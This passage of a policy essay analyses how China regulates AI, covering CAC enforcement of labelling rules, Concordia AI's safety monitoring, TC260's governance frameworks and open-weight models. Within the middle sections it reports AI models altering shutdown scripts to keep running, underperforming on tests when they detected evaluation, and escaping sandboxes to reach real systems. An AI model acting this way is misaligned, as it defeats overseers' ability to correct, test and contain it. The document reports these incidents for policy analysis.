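| Crackdown (2020 to late 2022) | High, thanks to facial recognition and surveillance technology | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Campaign against technology companies; rules on algorithms and deep synthesis |
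| Catch-Up (late 2022 to early 2025) | Low after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softened rules on generative AI |
| Crossroads (from early 2025) | High after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak economy; venture investment in AI start-ups down almost 50% | Unsettled; new labelling rules |

Economic growth fits this theory poorly. Regulation was lightest when the economy was growing by about 6.5 percent, and the crackdown began in 2020, when growth fell to 2.3 percent. Singer and Sheehan say the rebound to 8.4 percent in 2021 made it seem that the economy could withstand the crackdown, but the authorities had already stopped Ant's share sale and opened the Alibaba investigation in 2020. One could argue that leaders were responding to the mood rather than the annual figure, since China had restarted production while much of the world was still in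 chaos. The theory would then fit the timing, but its second driver would be another kind of confidence rather than growth itself.

Their claim that the two drivers diverged in 2025 for the first time since 2017 has a related problem. They themselves describe the Go-Go era as a time when growth was strong but China saw itself as technologically behind.

The leadership's technological confidence fits the record better, matching all three completed eras on its own. Regulation was light when confidence was low, strict when it was high, and light again when confidence was low again. But the three eras include only two changes of direction, which many other explanations would also fit. Nobody can measure the leadership's confidence directly, so Singer and Sheehan infer it largely from how well Chinese companies were doing.

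Zhang has even less evidence from the technology sector, where she built her model from a single complete cycle. She finds the same swings in Covid controls and property policy. Those cases give her model some support, but policies that stayed steady for years would be a harder test.

The two theories differ most on what ends a lenient period. Zhang attributes the change to a serious harm that leaders notice late, while Singer and Sheehan attribute it to success in AI. Singer and Sheehan's theory therefore predicts tighter control after a breakthrough like DeepSeek's, unless the weak economy holds leaders back, while Zhang's predicts little change.

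Western analysts' most direct evidence about daily regulatory practice is the number of generative AI services filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. They read the rise as a sign that the CAC is confident it can control what models output. They also suggest that officials may fear chatbots less than social media, because a chatbot's mistake reaches one user while a post can reach millions.

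But the increase is smaller than it looks, because the Interim Measures took effect in mid-August 2023 and the first figure covers only about four and a half months. The monthly rate rose by about 40 percent, from roughly 14 to 20. The totals also leave out services that the CAC refused or kept waiting, so they can't show whether approval became easier.

### Labels and campaigns since 2025

The CAC adopted the first major AI rule after DeepSeek's breakthrough, on labelling, in March 2025. Since that September, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with both a visible label and a metadata tag.

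Enforcement began within three months. In November 2025 the CAC announced that it had summoned the operators of a batch of apps, ordered corrections, and removed apps from stores or shut them down (MLex, *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules*, 2025). In February 2026 it reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content*, 2026). It also published a set of "typical cases" on 12 February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*, 2026). Publicising model cases is an example of the signalling that Zhang describes, except that here the signal is to be strict.

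Most of these penalties fell on people who posted content. But in April 2026 the CAC acted against ByteDance, one of the country's largest technology companies, after finding that three of its products had failed to label AI content properly: the video editor Jianying, the character app Maoxiang and the generative platform Jimeng. The measures included inquiries, warnings and orders to fix the problem, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The CAC also penalised the people responsible but gave no details, as Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) pointed out. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists the Interim Measures, which Zhang had treated mainly as encouragement for industry, among the legal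 grounds.

Two days later the CAC announced a wider campaign that covered both apps and model providers. The title of Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security* (2026) indicates that the campaign targeted data security as well as harmful content. The CAC published first results on 6 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) links them to Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu (better known as MiniMax), but a company's inclusion doesn't necessarily mean that the CAC punished it.

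The enforcement totals are large but hard to compare. Yicai Global (2026) reported in May that the CAC had penalised more than 68,000 accounts since January over short videos alone. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an automatically written summary from September, gives 49,000 accounts, 5.6 million posts and 2,400 apps. The later account figure is lower, so the two must cover different things and can't be read as a trend.

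The evidence best fits strict content control alongside leniency elsewhere. Part of the enforcement is routine, since the CAC issued a labelling rule, gave companies six months to prepare and then started checking. In the campaign of 2020 to 2022, by contrast, many agencies competed to punish the same companies, and a single announcement could wipe out $100 billion. This time, ByteDance received warnings and orders to correct its labels. The CAC also relaxed the rules on AI companions for industry in the same month, which counts against a general tightening. The July results are the main reason for doubt, since the campaign behind them reached model developers and included data security. If antitrust or financial regulators joined in, it would look much more like the start of another crackdown.

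Neither theory fully fits the evidence. Control increased somewhat after DeepSeek's success, as Singer and Sheehan's theory implies, but mostly in the area where the CAC had always been strict. Zhang was wrong to say that ByteDance would be "protected" if she meant it would not be publicly reprimanded. Her more careful prediction in the same interview, that regulators were "highly unlikely to take very aggressive action" against large AI companies, has held up so far.

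Her view has changed little. A few weeks after Xi met technology executives in February 2025, she said on The Cognitive Revolution's *China's Tech Tightrope* that AI regulation was still "really, really lax" and that leaders tend to notice problems too late. In *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* (2025), which the Dhaka Courier reprinted, she argued that centralisation lets China impose and drop sweeping controls quickly, but also makes the system fragile. Both statements came before the enforcement of 2026.

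The state may also be tightening control outside formal enforcement. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial authorities screened DeepSeek's prospective investors and that some of its employees had to hand in their passports. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the freedom private AI companies once enjoyed "did not last", and notes that DeepSeek, which at first avoided outside capital, was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed fund. A state-backed investor can influence a company without penalizing it, and the CAC's enforcement totals would not include that influence.

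## Evidence from monitoring AI safety activity

Concordia AI examines research papers, technical standards, speeches and company announcements for evidence of whether China is preparing for models that escape their operators' control or help someone build a weapon. A penalty for an unlabelled video reveals little about this. Concordia AI's work supports the view that "security" in Chinese policy now includes frontier AI safety as well as content control, so development and security need not conflict. Official vocabulary has widened in this way, but much less of the new concern has reached binding rules.

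### Four editions of one report

Concordia AI published the first *State of AI Safety in China* in October 2023. The report was about 160 pages long and covered domestic regulation, China's international positions, technical research, expert and public opinion, and how companies governed themselves. It concluded that China had powerful regulatory tools, including the algorithm registry and security reviews, but wasn't using them against frontier risks. At least thirteen notable laboratories had recently released safety research. The tests that companies described publicly mainly covered truthfulness and toxic content. The section on public opinion was the weakest because the available surveys were old, small and often imprecisely worded.

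The second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) opened its summary with research rather than regulation. It counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier safety a month over the previous six months and attributed a substantial portion to 11 research groups. It also emphasized diplomacy, including China's decision to sign the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI risk.

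Regulatory activity had slowed by the 2025 edition. In *AI Safety in China #21*, a mid-2025 issue of its newsletter, Concordia AI saw no rush to pass an AI Law and said that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms instead of frontier risks. Meanwhile, research was growing quickly. Concordia AI counted around 36 frontier safety papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

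The fourth edition came out on 14 July 2026. That spring the newsletter had covered the binding rules on AI companions and a 90-page report on AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself. The agent report, which had no legal force, proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. AI Safety in China noted that the report dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

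The paper counts require considerable judgement. To be counted, a paper has to be Chinese, technical and relevant to frontier safety. The 2024 edition included work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on testing models for "power-seeking". A paper with authors in two countries, or one on ordinary robustness, could be either counted or excluded.

The published figures also don't form a single series. The 2023 count of 13 covered notable laboratories with recent safety preprints, while the 2024 count of 11 covered only the groups behind a large share of frontier papers, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean a decline. The 2024 figure of nearly 15 papers is a six-month average, whereas 36 and 57 are totals for single months, which a conference deadline could distort. An increase of almost 60 percent in ten months is still large, but AI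 research as a whole has also grown, and a count of safety papers doesn't show whether safety's share of it rose.

### How "security" came to include loss of control

The best evidence of a change in official thinking comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance. It has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces concern about losing control of AI through the first two versions. The 2024 text said nobody could rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 text added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle.

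TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. It drafted the text with two bodies linked to the CAC, as well as research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Although the document is about security, its first principle begins with the growth camp's formula: 包容审慎、确保安全, which the official English contents page translates as "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety". Under this principle, regulators should tolerate new technology, use supervised "sandboxes" and leave room for mistakes. They should also act promptly against threats to national security or human survival.

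The new text is also much more specific about frontier risks. It describes models that altered shutdown scripts to keep running, deliberately did worse on tests when they detected that they were being evaluated, or escaped isolated environments and got into real systems. It calls for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks, and its introduction warns that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement. But the same list of risks includes illegal content, leaks of personal data and foreign export controls. TC260 has added frontier safety to the older meanings of *anquan* (安全) without dropping any of them.

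Wang Lihong of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau mixed the same concerns at a press conference on 1 September, listing five kinds of AI risk. According to *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (Sun, 2026), Wang cited recent cases in which technology giants' models had escaped test environments and attacked real systems, and called for high vigilance against "extreme" loss of control. Wang also said, in one clause of a passage on misuse, that AI was lowering the barriers to entry in biology and genetics. The clause concerned research that might cross ethical limits, not weapons. A headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* said the regulator had flagged "AIxBio risks", which makes the remark sound more important than it was. Wang's fifth risk was foreign "technological hegemony", including false test reports that smear other countries' models.

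Chinese leaders often say that safety helps development. At Davos in early 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a highway, whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work, as *AI Safety in China #19* reported. In July 2026, Xi used the image of a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and Xinhua insisted in its commentary on the speech that trustworthiness doesn't hold the industry back. Both comparisons are reasonable, since customers and officials will be slow to adopt agents they can't trust, but they don't settle how strict a regulator should be when a promising model fails a test.

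Some of the evidence for a wider meaning of security is weak. In *AI Safety in China #20*, Concordia AI took the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" in an essay on national security as a sign of concern about loss of control. Xi was already using that vocabulary in 2018, well before loss of control became a common topic in Chinese policy. The frameworks are better evidence because they describe loss of control explicitly.

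### Binding rules, standards and statements

In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on one edition of the report, Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng sorts Chinese policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Among the main texts, frontier risks appear mostly in those with the least legal force.

| Text | Legal force | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Binding | Content, training data and filing for public services |
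| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | Binding statute, but no new duties | AI in general terms |
| AI companion rules (April 2026) | Binding | Emotional dependence, suicide risk, minors |
| First national AI security standards (2025) | Technical standards | Current harms |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Official guidelines | Improper agent behaviour, "operational loss of control" |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Not binding | All of the above, plus deception, self-improvement and catastrophic risk |
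| CAC press conference (September 2026) | Statement | Five kinds of risk, including "extreme" loss of control |

The agent guidelines come closest to an exception. They tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and say users should keep the final decision on what an agent does.

Non-binding documents can later lead to binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the second framework as non-binding but thought it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence without rushing out new law. A standard can also become binding in practice if officials use it to decide whether to accept a company's filing. So far, standards work has focused on everyday problems.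 Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the safety benchmark Chinese authorities began building in July 2026 addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

### Whether to keep publishing model weights

Open-weight models are the hardest case for the idea that development and security support each other. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run and modify the model, and the developer can't recall it. TC260 says that users can remove or bypass the safeguards and that no one can update every copy. It also criticises closed models because their makers set the rules in private and outsiders struggle to audit them.

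Xi has encouraged open release. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, he told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and also warned about AI's rapid advance. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary. In August, K3 bypassed a sandbox that the British AI Security Institute was using to test it.

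Openness also has security benefits. The Straits Times reports that the model repository Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to investigate an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents. More tightly restricted American models had been less useful for the work. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* points to economic and diplomatic benefits as well, namely a larger market for Chinese chips and the spread of Chinese technical standards to developing countries. According to the paper, Beijing may settle on "tiered governance" (分级管理) to balance these gains against the risks.

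Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider their open distribution an unacceptable risk. That is probably right, but officials may also have had no clear power to stop it. The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public, and a developer who only publishes weights arguably doesn't provide one. Concordia AI read the export controls that China proposed in October as "not the end of open weight". Its autumn newsletters also covered a staged release of GLM 5.3 and curbs on Kimi's use for cyber offence, so companies have begun to look for options between full release and no release.

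### Sceptical readings

Some sceptics accept that Chinese concern about frontier risks is sincere but doubt that it is a high priority. Around the turn of 2026, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence might escape control, but gave this a medium-to-low governance priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *AI Safety in China #24* reported this, along with the think tank's finding that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse. The ranking probably comes from the study that Jeff Ding translated in *ChinAI #343* as a report on AI "Safety/Security", keeping both meanings of *anquan*. The ranking predates the escapes that Wang cited in September, so the think tank might rank the risk higher today.

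The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, can also be read in two ways. It calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. A Carnegie Endowment study of the association (2025) treats it as important evidence about a country that was promoting AI more strongly for economic growth while discussing catastrophic risks more concretely. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means a research *network* on AI development and safety, which sounds more like a way to coordinate existing institutions than an inspectorate. The association did bring AI safety to an official event in July 2025, when it hosted the Shanghai conference's first plenary on the subject. The head of a state-affiliated think tank warned there about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to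 Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

Other critics object to what the Chinese state means by safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but argues that the party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists. It calls key parts of the official view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". *Red Lines* (2026), a June report from the Center for a New American Security, treats Chinese AI as an instrument of party control and a growing threat to US national security. It counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. On this view, better control over a model could make it more dangerous, because the model would carry out the party's wishes more reliably. Concordia AI's research doesn't resolve that objection, because progress on preventing deception or weapons misuse is compatible with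 strict censorship.

Chinese officials have also refused to slow AI development. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, recounts that when American AI leaders renewed calls for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". President Trump also rejected restraint, so this refusal hardly sets China apart, but it does limit what Beijing's commitment to "human control" entails.

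### Concordia AI's access and its limits

Concordia AI's staff can read a standard in Chinese, compare it with the previous draft and meet some of the people involved, so they notice things that most foreign readers would miss. *AI Safety in China #26* followed official warnings about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, from technical notices to a Ministry of State Security guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a topic that drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote.

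Those relationships also create a conflict of interest. Concordia AI holds a forum at the state-backed Shanghai conference. Its speakers in 2026 included Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who leads TC260's working group on AI safety. An organisation in Beijing that depends on such access has reason to encourage officials who talk about safety and little reason to embarrass them.

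Its reporting is more critical than that position might suggest. It has repeatedly reported that binding rules and standards neglect frontier risks, and it pointed out that China's arms control white paper flagged AI's role in dual-use chemicals but omitted other weapons and cyber misuse. Selection is a more likely source of bias, because an organisation that monitors safety activity will find plenty of it, and a regular reader may forget how much larger the state's effort to promote AI is.

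Concordia AI's own tests of leading models are the best reason not to treat its paper counts as a measure of model safety. First-quarter 2026 results from its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform showed better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control, while Chinese researchers were publishing more safety papers than a year earlier. In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, but it had launched a new version of the platform before that update, and a change of method may explain part of the rise.

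University groups dominate the research, and their papers don't bind companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6 percent, and only nine models had results out by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests in private, and a count that goes back to 2021 probably includes many models too weak to pose a severe risk.
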